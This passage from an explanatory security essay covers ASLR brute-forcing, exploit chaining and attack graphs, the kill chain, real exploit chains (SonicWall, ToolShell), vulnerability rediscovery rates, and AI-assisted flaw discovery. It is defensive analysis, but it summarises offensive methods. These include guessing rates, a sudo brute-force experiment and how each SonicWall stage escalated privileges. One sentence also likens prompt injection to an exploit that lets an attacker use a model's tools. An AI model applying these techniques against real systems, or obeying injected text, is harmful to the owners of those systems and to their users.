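If a layout with k unpredictable bits stays fixed, the attacker can try each possibility once. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the attack takes (2ᵏ + 1)/2 tries on average, or roughly 2ᵏ⁻¹. If the system draws a new layout after every try, failures rule nothing out. Each guess then has a 1/2ᵏ chance of success, and the average is 2ᵏ tries. Because these tries are independent, the formula for repeated trying applies, and a 95% chance of success takes about three times 2ᵏ tries. Redrawing the layout therefore only doubles the average number of tries, and Shacham and colleagues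 point out that the defender could get the same effect by adding one more unpredictable bit.

*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study of randomization on desktop systems, uses 300 tries a second as its reference speed. At that rate:

| Unpredictable bits | Average tries, fixed layout | Average tries, redrawn layout | Average time (fixed / redrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 1.8 / 3.6 minutes |
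| 19 | 262,144 | 524,288 | 15 / 29 minutes |
| 28 | 134,217,728 | 268,435,456 | 5.2 / 10.4 days |
| 40 | about 550 billion | about 1.1 trillion | 58 / 116 years |

Shacham and colleagues tested the 16-bit case in 2004 against an Apache server on 32-bit Linux, with both address randomization and non-executable memory. That version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so they added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle module. Apache handles requests in child processes that share their parent's memory layout, so when a wrong guess crashed a child, the parent replaced it with another that had the same layout. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the standard library's location, and one further request gave the researchers control of the server process. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810.

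The conditions suited the attackers. The two machines shared a fast local network, Apache ran up to 150 child processes at once, and the program had left a pointer to the attackers' data where they could use it, so they didn't have to guess a second random address. The result still showed that 16 bits were too few for a server that keeps restarting after crashes.

### What changed with 64-bit systems

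Longer addresses leave more room for randomness. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 unpredictable bits, and thought nobody could make enough guesses to find them without being noticed. Actual systems have fewer. Linux developers settled on 28 bits for the region that holds libraries. In *x86*, a change to the Linux kernel, the programmer Daniel Cashman describes this as a compromise between security and keeping free memory in large, unbroken stretches.

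*The Illusion of Randomness* measured address randomization on the main operating systems by recording millions of addresses. Most memory regions on Linux had nearly 29 bits of randomness. Windows 11 had only 17 bits for a program's own code and 19 for libraries, and macOS on Apple's M1 chip had under 12 for a program's own code. Windows chooses the positions of a program's code and libraries only when the machine starts, and macOS does the same for libraries. An attacker who already runs a program on the machine may therefore be able to learn a library's position from that program, and the position stays the same until the next restart.

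Linux also lost some of its randomness by accident. From kernel version 5.18, a performance improvement made it place libraries of 2 MB or more at multiples of 2 MB instead of 4 KB. That left 512 times fewer possible positions, a loss of nine bits of randomness. The standard library had grown past 2 MB on some systems. *ASLRn't*, a blog post by zolutal, found that the library's randomness fell from 28 bits to 19 in 64-bit programs. 32-bit programs had only eight random bits, so the library loaded at the same address every time. Ubuntu's developers responded by increasing the number of random bits for version 24.04.

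*The Illusion of Randomness* tests how much protection 19 bits of randomness provide by exploiting a known memory flaw in an old version of sudo, the Linux program that grants administrator privileges. Linux randomizes the memory layout each time sudo starts, so the attack should take 2^19, or 524,288, tries on average. Over 500 runs, it took an average of 555,765 tries and about 33 minutes. With eight copies of the exploit running in parallel, the first one succeeded after about four minutes. The attacker already had an account on the machine and could restart sudo as often as they liked.

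Attackers with a better method need fewer guesses. A system normally moves a whole library as one block, so one leaked address reveals every other address in it. Leaks from other parts of memory can also help. On Linux, knowing an address in the heap (the memory a program requests while it runs) leaves only 13 unpredictable bits in the position of the program's own code, or about 8,000 possibilities. An attacker may also be able to fill memory with copies of their data so that more guesses succeed. One published exploit improved its odds to 1 in 4,096 this way, so at 300 tries a second it takes about 14 seconds to succeed.

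An attacker already running code on the machine can sometimes work out the memory layout by measurement. *AVX Timing Side-Channel Attacks against Address Space Layout Randomization* (2023) reports finding the region that holds the Windows 10 kernel by timing certain memory operations. The region had 262,144 possible positions, and finding the right one took 60 milliseconds on average, but nine bits of the kernel's address within the region still had to be found.

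Moving to 64-bit addresses has mostly ended blind address guessing over a network on systems that randomize at least 28 bits of the address. It has done much less to stop attackers who can read memory or already run code on the machine.

### When an exploit fails

A failed exploit crashes the victim's copy of a program and may alert the victim, whereas a fuzzer can crash its own copy thousands of times with almost no consequence.

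The inventors of the randomization that Shacham and colleagues defeated had suggested adding a monitor that reacts to crashes, but Shacham and colleagues saw little value in this. If the monitor shuts the server down, anyone who can crash the server can take it offline. If it alerts an administrator instead, the 216 seconds the attack takes are too short for a diagnosis. An attacker can also avoid triggering the monitor by guessing more slowly, for example nine times a minute if it reacts to ten. At that rate, and with a fixed layout, the attack takes two and a half days on average against 16 bits of randomization, but 28 years against 28 bits. Crash monitoring is therefore much more useful on a system with good randomization than on the one they attacked.

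An attacker can also lose the exploit after a failure, because crash records or a captured copy of the malicious input may lead defenders to the flaw. No failure was needed in RomCom's case, where ESET's discovery of one archive was enough to get the WinRAR flaw patched.

Every added step makes an exploit more likely to fail. If four steps each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole exploit works about 66% of the time. That may be good enough for a criminal with thousands of possible victims, but it is much less attractive to someone who wants one particular company's records and may only get one try.

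Exploit writers have to decide whether a flaw is worth the work. Dullien (2016) notes in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* that people used to barter exploits and now sell them. Suppose an exploit costs $60,000 in labour, works on 66% of targets, and earns $1,000 each time it works. The attacker then has to use it on about 91 targets to break even, not counting the risk of exposure. A flaw in a program that few people run won't offer that many targets. Some flaws give the attacker only privileges they already needed to reach the flaw, and others are useless without a second flaw that nobody has found. If a logic flaw or a stolen password leads to the same data, the attacker has little reason to spend weeks on a memory flaw.

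Partly for these reasons, attackers are known to use only a small share of disclosed vulnerabilities. Most of these reasons make a flaw harder to exploit, not impossible, so a flaw that isn't worth exploiting this year may become worth it if someone finds the missing second flaw or an easier way to build the exploit.

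## Chaining exploits until a protected resource is reached

A flaw that isn't worth exploiting by itself may supply what another exploit needs. Researchers who study such combinations describe each exploit by what it requires and what it provides. An exploit may require an account on one machine, a network connection to another, or knowledge such as a password, and it provides more access or knowledge of these kinds. In an exploit chain, the starting position and the earlier exploits together supply everything the next exploit requires. The same description fits a prompt injection, which requires a model to read the attacker's text and may let the attacker use the model's tools.

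### A small company's network

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a database that accepts connections only from the company's file server. The file server accepts connections from the office computers and from the public web server. An attacker on the internet can connect only to the web server, but can get from there to the records by exploiting four weaknesses.

| Weakness | Requires | Provides |
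|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the web application | A connection to the web server | An ordinary account on the web server |
| Flaw in the web server's operating system | An ordinary account on the web server | The administrator account on the web server |
| Reused password | The administrator account, which can read the saved password, and a connection to the file server | Access to the file server |
| Database password in a backup script | Access to the file server, and a connection from there to the database | The customer records |

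Only the web application and the operating system contain software flaws. The other two weaknesses exist because an administrator used the same password on two machines and someone wrote another password into a script.

An attack graph is a map of the positions an attacker can hold and the exploits that lead from one to another. So far, this company's graph is a single line:

internet → ordinary account on the web server → administrator account on the web server → file server → customer database

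Real networks have more than one route an attacker can take. Suppose the company's accountant opens every email attachment and keeps the file server connected as a network drive. An attacker can email the accountant a malicious attachment, take over the office computer, and read the file server with the accountant's privileges. This route joins the other one at the file server, and on either route the attacker then needs the database password in the backup script.

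### Retries and detection

The route through the web server has four steps. If each try at a step works half the time, an attacker who tries each step once has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of completing all four. With five independent tries per step, the chance of completing each step rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, and the chance of completing all four rises to 0.969⁴, or about 88%.

Failed tries may alert the defenders, however. Suppose that the attacker can retry without limit, but the defenders notice each failure with probability d and then shut the attacker out for good. Each try works with probability s. With probability (1 − s)(1 − d), it fails unnoticed and leaves the attacker where they were before. The chance P of eventually completing the step is therefore

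P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P

and solving for P gives

P = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

| Tries per step (s = 0.5) | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all four |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 6% |
| Five, none noticed | 97% | 88% |
| Unlimited, d = 0.1 | 91% | 68% |
| Unlimited, d = 0.5 | 67% | 20% |
| Unlimited, d = 1 | 50% | 6% |

If d is zero, P is 1 however small s is, so a less reliable exploit only takes the attacker longer. But if d is 0.1, an attacker whose tries work one time in ten completes all four steps about 8% of the time, compared with 68% for one whose tries work half the time. Attackers therefore have a good reason to rehearse on their own copy of the software, where nobody sees the failures.

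The formula behind these figures treats tries as independent, so, like the simpler one for repeated trying, it overstates the chances when tries share a reason to fail. It also assumes that defenders notice only failures. If each of the first three successes also had a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, the 68% would fall to about 50%. On the other hand, the formula assumes that detection ends the attack, whereas a real attacker may lose one foothold and come back with everything they have learned. Finally, it assumes the attacker has unlimited time, during which nobody changes the reused password or installs a patch.

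### Computing an attack graph

Penetration testers used to draw attack graphs by hand, often on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) considers this impractical for graphs with more than a hundred nodes. Sheyner and colleagues automated the job with model checking in a 2002 paper, reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004).

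A model checker takes a description of a system and a claim about it, and either confirms the claim or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it. Here, the description covers the machines, their flaws, the connections between them and the available exploits, and the claim is that the attacker never becomes administrator of a particular machine. Any sequence that breaks the claim is an attack. An ordinary model checker stops after producing one. Sheyner and colleagues modified the NuSMV model checker to find all the situations from which the attacker can still reach the goal, and to keep every step between them. The resulting graph contains every attack that the description allows and omits flaws that don't help with this goal.

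Their first example, with two target machines and four exploits, took about five seconds. Adding two machines and four more exploits produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections, which took two hours to build. Model checking took only five minutes of that, and they hoped to speed up the rest. But each node represents a complete description of the network and the attacker's privileges. The larger example used 229 yes-or-no facts for this, and each additional fact can double the number of possible descriptions.

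Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, avoid this growth by assuming that nothing an attacker does takes away an option they already have. Under this assumption, which they call monotonicity, the attacker never has to backtrack, so a program can store one node per fact instead of one per combination of facts. The larger example would need at most 229 nodes.

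The program marks the nodes in layers, beginning with everything that is true at the start, then everything a single exploit can add, then whatever those additions make possible. It stops when a round adds nothing. In the small company, the ordinary account on the web server and the accountant's computer are in the first layer, the administrator account and the file server are in the second, and the customer records are in the third. Every round but the last marks at least one new fact, so there is at most one more round than there are facts. With N facts and M exploits, the work grows at worst in proportion to N² × M.

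Some exploits break the monotonicity assumption. Sheyner and colleagues modelled one that takes over a machine through its remote login program and stops that program in the process. Ammann and colleagues reply that an attacker who controls the machine can usually restart the program. Their university's security laboratory had spent over a year encoding exploits from penetration-testing courses without finding a case harder to reconcile with the assumption, though they call this "hardly a guarantee". *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* is harsher, stating in its abstract that methods based on monotonicity are "unable to represent real-world situations".

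Detection is the most important exception for repeated attacks, and Ammann and colleagues leave it out. A monotonic graph of the small company shows that the four-step route exists, but it is the same whether defenders notice 10% or 50% of failed attempts.

Model checking can take detection into account. In Sheyner and colleagues' first example, a detector monitors traffic between the internet and two target machines, but not traffic between the machines. The attacker wants full control of the second machine, which holds a database. The researchers assigned each exploit an arbitrary chance of detection, such as 80% for the remote login exploit. The attacker's best plan is to use that exploit on the first machine and do everything else from there, which the detector can't observe. This gives a 20% chance of reaching the goal undetected. Adding a detector on the database machine lowers that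 chance only to 16%, while adding one between the two machines instead lowers it to 2.5%. An attacker who targets the database machine directly also has a 2.5% chance of getting past the original detector, so the best plan has apparently changed to a direct attack.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) keeps the monotonicity assumption and writes the analysis as logical rules. Under one rule, roughly, an attacker who can connect to a network program can run code with its privileges if the program has a flaw that lets outsiders run code. Under another, an attacker who can change a user's files can gain that user's privileges, because the user may run a program the attacker has altered. The rules cover general methods of attack, so a newly published flaw rarely requires a new rule. Facts about particular machines come from vulnerability scanners and public databases. Once scanners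 had collected these facts, MulVAL could analyse an artificial network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds.

The tool was also useful on a real network with about 700 users. Its scanner found four known flaws on the workstations, but only one, in an image library, gave an outsider a route to the users' files. Exploiting the other three required an account on the workstations, which only trusted users had. The administrators patched the image library. Fixing the other three would have meant restarting machines that normally ran for months, and the analysis suggested that those fixes could wait. That conclusion holds only if nobody steals a trusted user's password.

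### Choosing what to fix

The small company can block both routes to its records by removing the database password from the backup script. It can also block both by fixing the web application and stopping malicious attachments before they reach the accountant. The second option needs both of its fixes, even though the first option blocks both routes with one.

A set of fixes that contains no unnecessary ones is easy to compute. The defender can start by blocking every exploit, then go through them one at a time and unblock each one that doesn't put the goal back within the attacker's reach. Finding the smallest set is much harder. Sheyner and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Trying every combination of 30 possible fixes means checking about a billion.

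Jha and colleagues show that this is a version of a well-known problem called minimum hitting set. Each route to the goal uses a set of exploits, and the defender has to block at least one exploit from every set. Good approximations exist. A simple one is to block the exploit that appears in the most routes, cross those routes off, and repeat until none is left. In the small company, this picks the database password immediately. If no exploit appears in more than n of the sets, the result is at most

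1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

times as large as the smallest possible set. For n = 1,000, that is about 7.5 times. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the result may be much closer to the smallest set. The smallest set may not be the one a company wants anyway, since one fix might mean shutting down the web server while two others take an afternoon.

### What the graphs leave out

An attack graph contains only the flaws that someone has entered, so a graph built from scanner results contains no zero-days. Ou and colleagues partly address this by adding imaginary flaws to the programs and checking whether the network would still be safe. On an artificial network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, testing the imaginary flaws one at a time took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. This method shows how much a network depends on any one program being free of flaws, but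 it can't reveal where the real flaws are. It also covers only the programs and types of flaw already in the model.

Even for known flaws, the necessary details can be missing. MulVAL couldn't handle flaws that leak or alter data without giving the attacker control, because its database didn't record which data was at risk. MulVAL could reason about 84% of the 202 Red Hat Linux flaws that had formal definitions. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) identifies similar problems more widely, including the difficulty of finding out what each exploit needs and which machines an attacker can connect to from each position.

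Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, checked MulVAL's predictions against real attacks. They built networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 target machines in total, and gave MulVAL the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner. Two teams, one from Sweden's defence research agency and one from its armed forces, then attacked the networks for two days. The teams compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise. This was more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as possible to compromise, so random guessing would have been more accurate.

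Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame the scanner's errors and the way MulVAL interpreted the vulnerability data. Earlier research had found that scanners detect only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. MulVAL's logic seems sound, and they expect it to give accurate results from accurate input. The test was also unusual in that the software was more out of date than in a typical company, and the simulated employees clicked every link and opened every attachment. Two days may have been too short for the teams to try every machine that MulVAL had classed as possible to compromise, but that can't explain why they compromised so many that it had classed as safe.

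### The kill chain and ATT&CK

In 2011, computer scientists at the defence company Lockheed Martin proposed a simpler way of describing an intrusion. They named it the kill chain, after a military term, and divided it into seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: choosing a target and looking for weaknesses.
2. Weaponization: preparing a malicious file or program that exploits one of them.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target, for example by email.
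4. Exploitation: triggering the vulnerability.
5. Installation: adding a way to get back in.
6. Command and control: communicating with the compromised machine.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came for, such as stealing data.

The model is a tool for defenders. If an attacker has to complete every phase, blocking any one of them stops the intrusion. US Senate investigators used the phases to examine the 2013 data breach at the retailer Target, and identified several points where the company's controls had failed to prevent or detect the attack.

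Critics object that the model is linear, while real intrusions repeat the same steps. In the small company, exploiting the web application takes the attacker through the first six phases. The attacker then has to find and exploit three more weaknesses, all within the seventh phase. Critics also point out that defenders can do little about the earliest phases, which happen outside their network, and that the model leads defenders to focus on the network's perimeter at the expense of attackers who are already inside.

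Supporters of the model can reply that it describes a single attempt, and that an analyst can apply it again each time the attacker moves to a new position. Later versions make this easier. The security company FireEye stresses in its version that a threat doesn't end after one cycle, and Paul Pols's Unified Kill Chain, from 2017, has 18 phases, including ones inside the network. This reply answers the complaint about the model's shape, but it weakens the promise to defenders, because stopping one phase now stops only one attempt. The small company could protect its web server perfectly and still lose its records through the accountant's email. Blocking a single step stops the whole attack only when every route passes through that step, and an analyst needs an attack graph to check that.

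MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' known behaviour. It lists techniques, such as extracting saved passwords, under the tactics they serve, such as privilege escalation (gaining more privileges) or lateral movement (getting from one machine to another). The tactics have no fixed order, so an analyst can record an intrusion that returns to the same tactic several times. But the catalogue doesn't show which techniques would make others possible on a particular network.

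### Three flaws in one appliance

SonicWall's SMA 1000 series are devices that let employees connect to their company's network from outside. In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group obtained an exploit that combined three flaws to take complete control of one. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, the group's review of the zero-days of 2025, describe what each stage gained:

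1. The attacker began with no account. A weakness in the way the device created sign-on tokens gave them a session as its built-in administrator. SonicWall had patched this flaw in January 2025.
2. That session gave access to the management website, but not to the operating system underneath. The website accepted data back from the user's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it, and this let the attacker run commands with the website's own, limited privileges. SonicWall had fixed this in March 2024.
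3. A service inside the device accepted connections only from the device itself. The attacker's commands now came from there, and a flaw in the service gave them full privileges. This was a zero-day, which SonicWall patched in December 2025 after Google reported it.

An outsider couldn't connect to the internal service, so the zero-day was no use to them without the earlier stages. Installing the two older patches would have broken this chain, but the zero-day would still have been available to anyone who found another way to run commands on the device.

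This chain would also have been difficult to predict with an attack graph. SonicWall made the March 2024 fix without an announcement or a CVE record, and nobody had published the zero-day. A graph built from CVE records before December 2025 would therefore have included only one of the three flaws.

Attacks on phones regularly use long chains because sandboxes and other mitigations often prevent a single exploit from getting far. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. Fifteen were in mobile operating systems, up from nine in 2024, partly because several of the discovered chains used three or more vulnerabilities. One Android chain combined flaws in Chrome's web page renderer, a graphics library and a graphics driver.

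The review doesn't give the number of such chains or the share of attacks that used one. It counts zero-days, so a chain of three adds three to the total, while an n-day in a chain adds nothing. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because researchers recovered more complete chains in 2025 than in earlier years, when they had sometimes found only one part.

Some attackers needed only one flaw. A system service on Samsung phones scanned the user's pictures, opening image files with its full privileges instead of in a sandbox. A flaw in its image library let attackers run their own code inside the service by sending a malicious picture, apparently over WhatsApp. Google found no sign that they could make the phone download the picture automatically, so a user would probably have had to tap on it if it came from a stranger. The service already had access to every photo and video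 in the phone's media store, so the attackers could reach them all without a second exploit.

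## What fixing a flaw does to the attacker's supply

Installing SonicWall's two older patches would have broken the chain that Google recovered, but it would have removed only two flaws from a supply of unknown size. Weissman objects to "hack and patch" because the vendor has to fix every flaw to stop an attacker who needs only one. The strength of this objection depends on how many other flaws exist and how often attackers and defenders find the same ones.

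### Anderson's million flaws

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, puts numbers on the problem. Suppose that a large product such as Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, and that finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year. A government defender has the source code, dozens of experts and reports from allied countries, which together amount to 10 million hours a year. As long as most of the flaws are still undiscovered,

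flaws found ≈ number of flaws × hours of testing ÷ hours per flaw

The attacker finds about one flaw in a year and the defender about 10,000. That is only 1% of the million flaws, so there is a 99% chance that the defender doesn't know about the attacker's flaw. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 flaws and a 10% chance, but finding that many would take 100 million hours.) The defender would need about 69 years for an even chance of finding that one flaw, and by then the attacker would have found nearly 70 flaws.

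The defender's trouble is that the flaws are both numerous and individually rare. Any flaw will do for the attacker, so a million rare ones are as good as a hundred easy ones. The defender has to find the particular flaw that the attacker has. In every row of this table, the attacker finds about one flaw in 1,000 hours:

| Flaws in the program | Hours to find a particular flaw | Share the defender finds in 10 million hours |
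|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 63% |
| 100 | 100,000 | almost 100% |

Much of the argument about patching is therefore an argument about which row real software resembles.

Anderson considers the reply that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. The attacker then needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, and could get them by recruiting 100 volunteers or trading information with other attackers. The defender still has 100 times as many hours, but only a 1% chance of knowing about the flaw the attacker found.

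The objection is weaker where an attacker needs more than one flaw. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it earns, even if the system still has flaws. Sandboxes raise that cost by forcing attackers to chain several flaws. Fixing any one of them breaks the chain until the attacker finds a replacement.

### Do the flaws run out?

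In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla asks whether finding and publishing flaws does any measurable good. Publishing a patch alerts attackers to the flaw, and many machines stay unpatched for months, so publication leads to break-ins that might never have happened otherwise.

Suppose a well-meaning researcher is the first to find some flaw. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody finds it again, it does no harm. If an attacker does find it, there is a period of private exploitation, followed by public exploitation once somebody notices. Publishing straight away avoids only the private period. If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw again, publishing reduces the expected cost of break-ins only when

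p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, p has to be above 80%. The argument doesn't cover flaws that attackers already use, such as the one in WinRAR. Anything that makes people install patches sooner also weakens the argument, because it reduces the damage from public exploitation.

The value of p depends on the supply of flaws. If a program's flaws are running out, new reports should become rarer as the program ages. If reports keep arriving at the same rate, the supply is effectively unlimited, and nobody is likely to find any particular flaw again.

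Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which flaws were found in four programs released between 1996 and 2000: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 known flaws. He found no significant downward trend in any of them, except on one test at the end of each series, where he considered the data unreliable. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is a weaker claim than that the rate is constant.

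In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter did find a decline in reports of older vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD. They chose OpenBSD because its developers have long prioritized security, so if flaws weren't running out there, they presumably weren't running out in less careful projects either. They searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities entered it. All 140 came to light between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of them were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The one statistical model that fitted the data well estimated that 67.6% of the older flaws had been found by the end of the study, which would leave about 42.

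The decline was slow. The median lifetime of the older flaws, counted from the start of the study, was at least 2.6 years. New code also kept adding to the supply. OpenBSD's developers released a version roughly every six months, and Ozment and Schechter list the flaws that came to light in each of the 15 release periods. Leaving out the middle period gives this comparison:

| Release periods | Older flaws | Flaws from newer code | Total |
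|---|---|---|---|
| First seven | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Last seven | 29 | 31 | 60 |

The older flaws fell by nearly half, but the total fell by less than a fifth.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Ozment and Schechter criticise Rescorla's database for sometimes omitting older versions that a flaw affected, which makes the flaw look newer than it is. Rescorla knew about this error but expected it to exaggerate any decline, so it doesn't easily explain why he found none. Sample size doesn't easily explain it either, at least for Windows and Solaris, which each had more flaws than the 87 in OpenBSD. OpenBSD may really have been different. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking, so a fall in reports might mean that searchers had lost interest, and steady reports might mean that people were searching harder for fewer remaining flaws.

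*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) predicted a decline for OpenBSD, but the larger dataset in *Milk or Wine* showed that the decline started later and was slower. Later work also supports a slow decline. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and concludes that both become more secure with time, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code.

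### How often two people find the same flaw

A critic of Rescorla's paper objected on a mailing list that, in the critic's experience, different people very often find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that nobody had studied enough. Two teams published measurements in 2017, and their results differ by a factor of two to four.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of zero-days. The risk that somebody else would discover one of these flaws was 0.87% within 90 days, according to CyberScoop, and 5.7% within a year, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Over the whole life of the collection, 40% of the flaws became public. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

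In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that a second party had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, a second party had reported two of 57 flaws. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automatic fuzzing system. The revised figures count only reports from different parties, though Google's fuzzing system can be one of them.

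The two teams measured different things. RAND began with flaws that a private group was keeping secret and counted how many became public, which left out any that a second attacker found and also kept secret. Herr and colleagues began with flaws that somebody had already reported, in popular programs that many people search at the same time, often with the same tools. Such flaws are probably easier to find than those in a specialist's private collection.

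The figures from Herr and colleagues and from RAND both measure the share of flaws that were reported a second time before the public learned of them, although Herr and colleagues compare the two results as yearly rates. Second reports usually stop after a patch, because there is little reason to report a publicly known flaw. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. If the flaws had stayed secret longer, more of them might have been found again, so both studies probably undercount rediscovery.

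These rates make Rescorla's condition hard to meet. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7%, publishing a flaw reduces the cost of break-ins only if private exploitation costs more than 16 times as much as public exploitation. The threshold falls to about 3.6 times at 21.9% and 1.5 times at 40%. The 40% rate is closest to Rescorla's p, which covers the whole life of the software, but it comes from a small and possibly unrepresentative collection. His model also treats every rediscoverer as an attacker, which overstates the case for publishing.

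The rates also fit poorly with a program in which every flaw is as rare as Anderson's, because a second finder would then hardly ever appear within a month. Real programs probably mix very rare flaws with others that many searchers come across. Rediscovery also depends on where people are looking. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for about two years before Google and a Finnish company found it independently within days of each other. When defenders fix the flaws they find, attackers who search in the same places with the same tools therefore lose the most, while those who search differently lose much less.

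### Fixes that leave the cause in place

Some patches block the reported exploit but leave another way to reach the same mistake, or leave the same mistake in nearby code. An attacker can learn from the patch where the flaw was, and so has a good idea of where to look next.

In 2015, researchers disclosed flaws in Stagefright, the library that Android used to handle media files. An attacker could take over a phone by sending it a media message, without any action from the user. Herr and colleagues note that the patch for the original flaw left many related flaws unfixed, several of which other people found independently.

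Attackers regularly exploit flaws that earlier fixes left behind. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, counted 18 that attackers had used in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days that attackers had used the year before. These attackers didn't need to find a new kind of mistake, because they could start from one that somebody else had already reported or exploited.

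The 2025 ToolShell case involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. At a hacking contest in Berlin that May, a researcher took over a SharePoint server by combining two flaws. One let an outsider get past the sign-in check, and the other let them run their own code. Microsoft patched both on 8 July. By 18 July, attackers were breaking into patched servers using variants that got round the patches. Microsoft began releasing stronger patches on 20 July.

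Those patches blocked the original attack, but on some servers the attackers had already copied the cryptographic keys that SharePoint uses to recognise its own data. Anyone with these keys could forge data that a patched server would still trust, so the owners also had to replace the keys.

Weissman's flaw generalization is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but it takes time, and a vendor whose customers are under attack has reason to release a narrow fix first.

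### Removing a whole class of flaws

Anderson thinks defenders can overcome the disadvantage his arithmetic shows if one fix removes many flaws. For example, if half the security flaws are buffer overflows of a certain kind, a new compiler might remove them all. In his calculation, the defender would take about 69 years to find half of a million flaws individually. Removing half of them with a compiler would immediately double the time the attacker needs to find a flaw, even if nobody knew where the removed flaws were.

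Memory-safe languages apply this idea to most of the memory flaws that exploit writers rely on. In C and C++, the programmer is responsible for keeping every read and write inside the right piece of memory, and for not using memory after releasing it. In a language such as Rust, the compiler rejects most code that could break these rules and adds checks that stop the program before it reads or writes past the end of a buffer. Programmers can switch off some of this protection for particular sections of code.

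Google now writes much of its new Android code in memory-safe languages, mainly Rust, and has left most of the old code in place. According to Google, memory flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall only because other kinds of flaws became more common.

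Android's developers got this result without rewriting the old code because they added far fewer new memory flaws. People kept finding and fixing the old ones, as they did in OpenBSD. The figures come from the company that made the change. Android's developers also adopted other defences over the same years, so the languages may not explain the whole result.

A memory-safe language doesn't help with logic flaws. The online shop that shows customers other people's orders would still do so if it were written in Rust, and a Rust version of WinRAR could still write a file to the wrong folder.

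Anderson's other escape is to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its flaws, which would move the system towards the bottom row of the table. He didn't expect this to happen soon, because such a system would be harder to write applications for, and platform owners depend on application developers.

### What AI-assisted discovery changes for defenders

Mythos Preview's results suggest that defenders may soon have far more than Anderson's 10 million hours. Since April 2026, Anthropic and its partners have used the model to look for flaws in widely used software, in an effort called Project Glasswing. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, an opinion piece by the head of a security company, says they reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month.

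Far fewer have been published. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck, reviewing the first half of 2026, found 126 published CVEs from Glasswing's more than 23,000 findings, or about one for every 180. By late May, reviewers had checked few of the findings and maintainers had fixed fewer still, so the unpublished ones aren't necessarily false alarms.

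Timing explains part of the gap. The project had been running for less than three months when VulnCheck's review period ended, and vendors often wait for a patch before publishing a flaw. Some fixes never get a CVE record, as with SonicWall's in March 2024. The number of published CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws the project has removed, though it doesn't show that all 23,000 findings have been fixed.

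CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 covered 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206, set in June. CyberScoop takes this as a sign of what AI-assisted searching may bring for the rest of the year, but doesn't say how many of the 622 were found with AI.

Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's review, thinks that the evidence so far favours defenders. Anderson's example suggests that the advantage could depend on how far the technology goes. Suppose that AI speeds up the attacker and the defender by the same factor, and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it:

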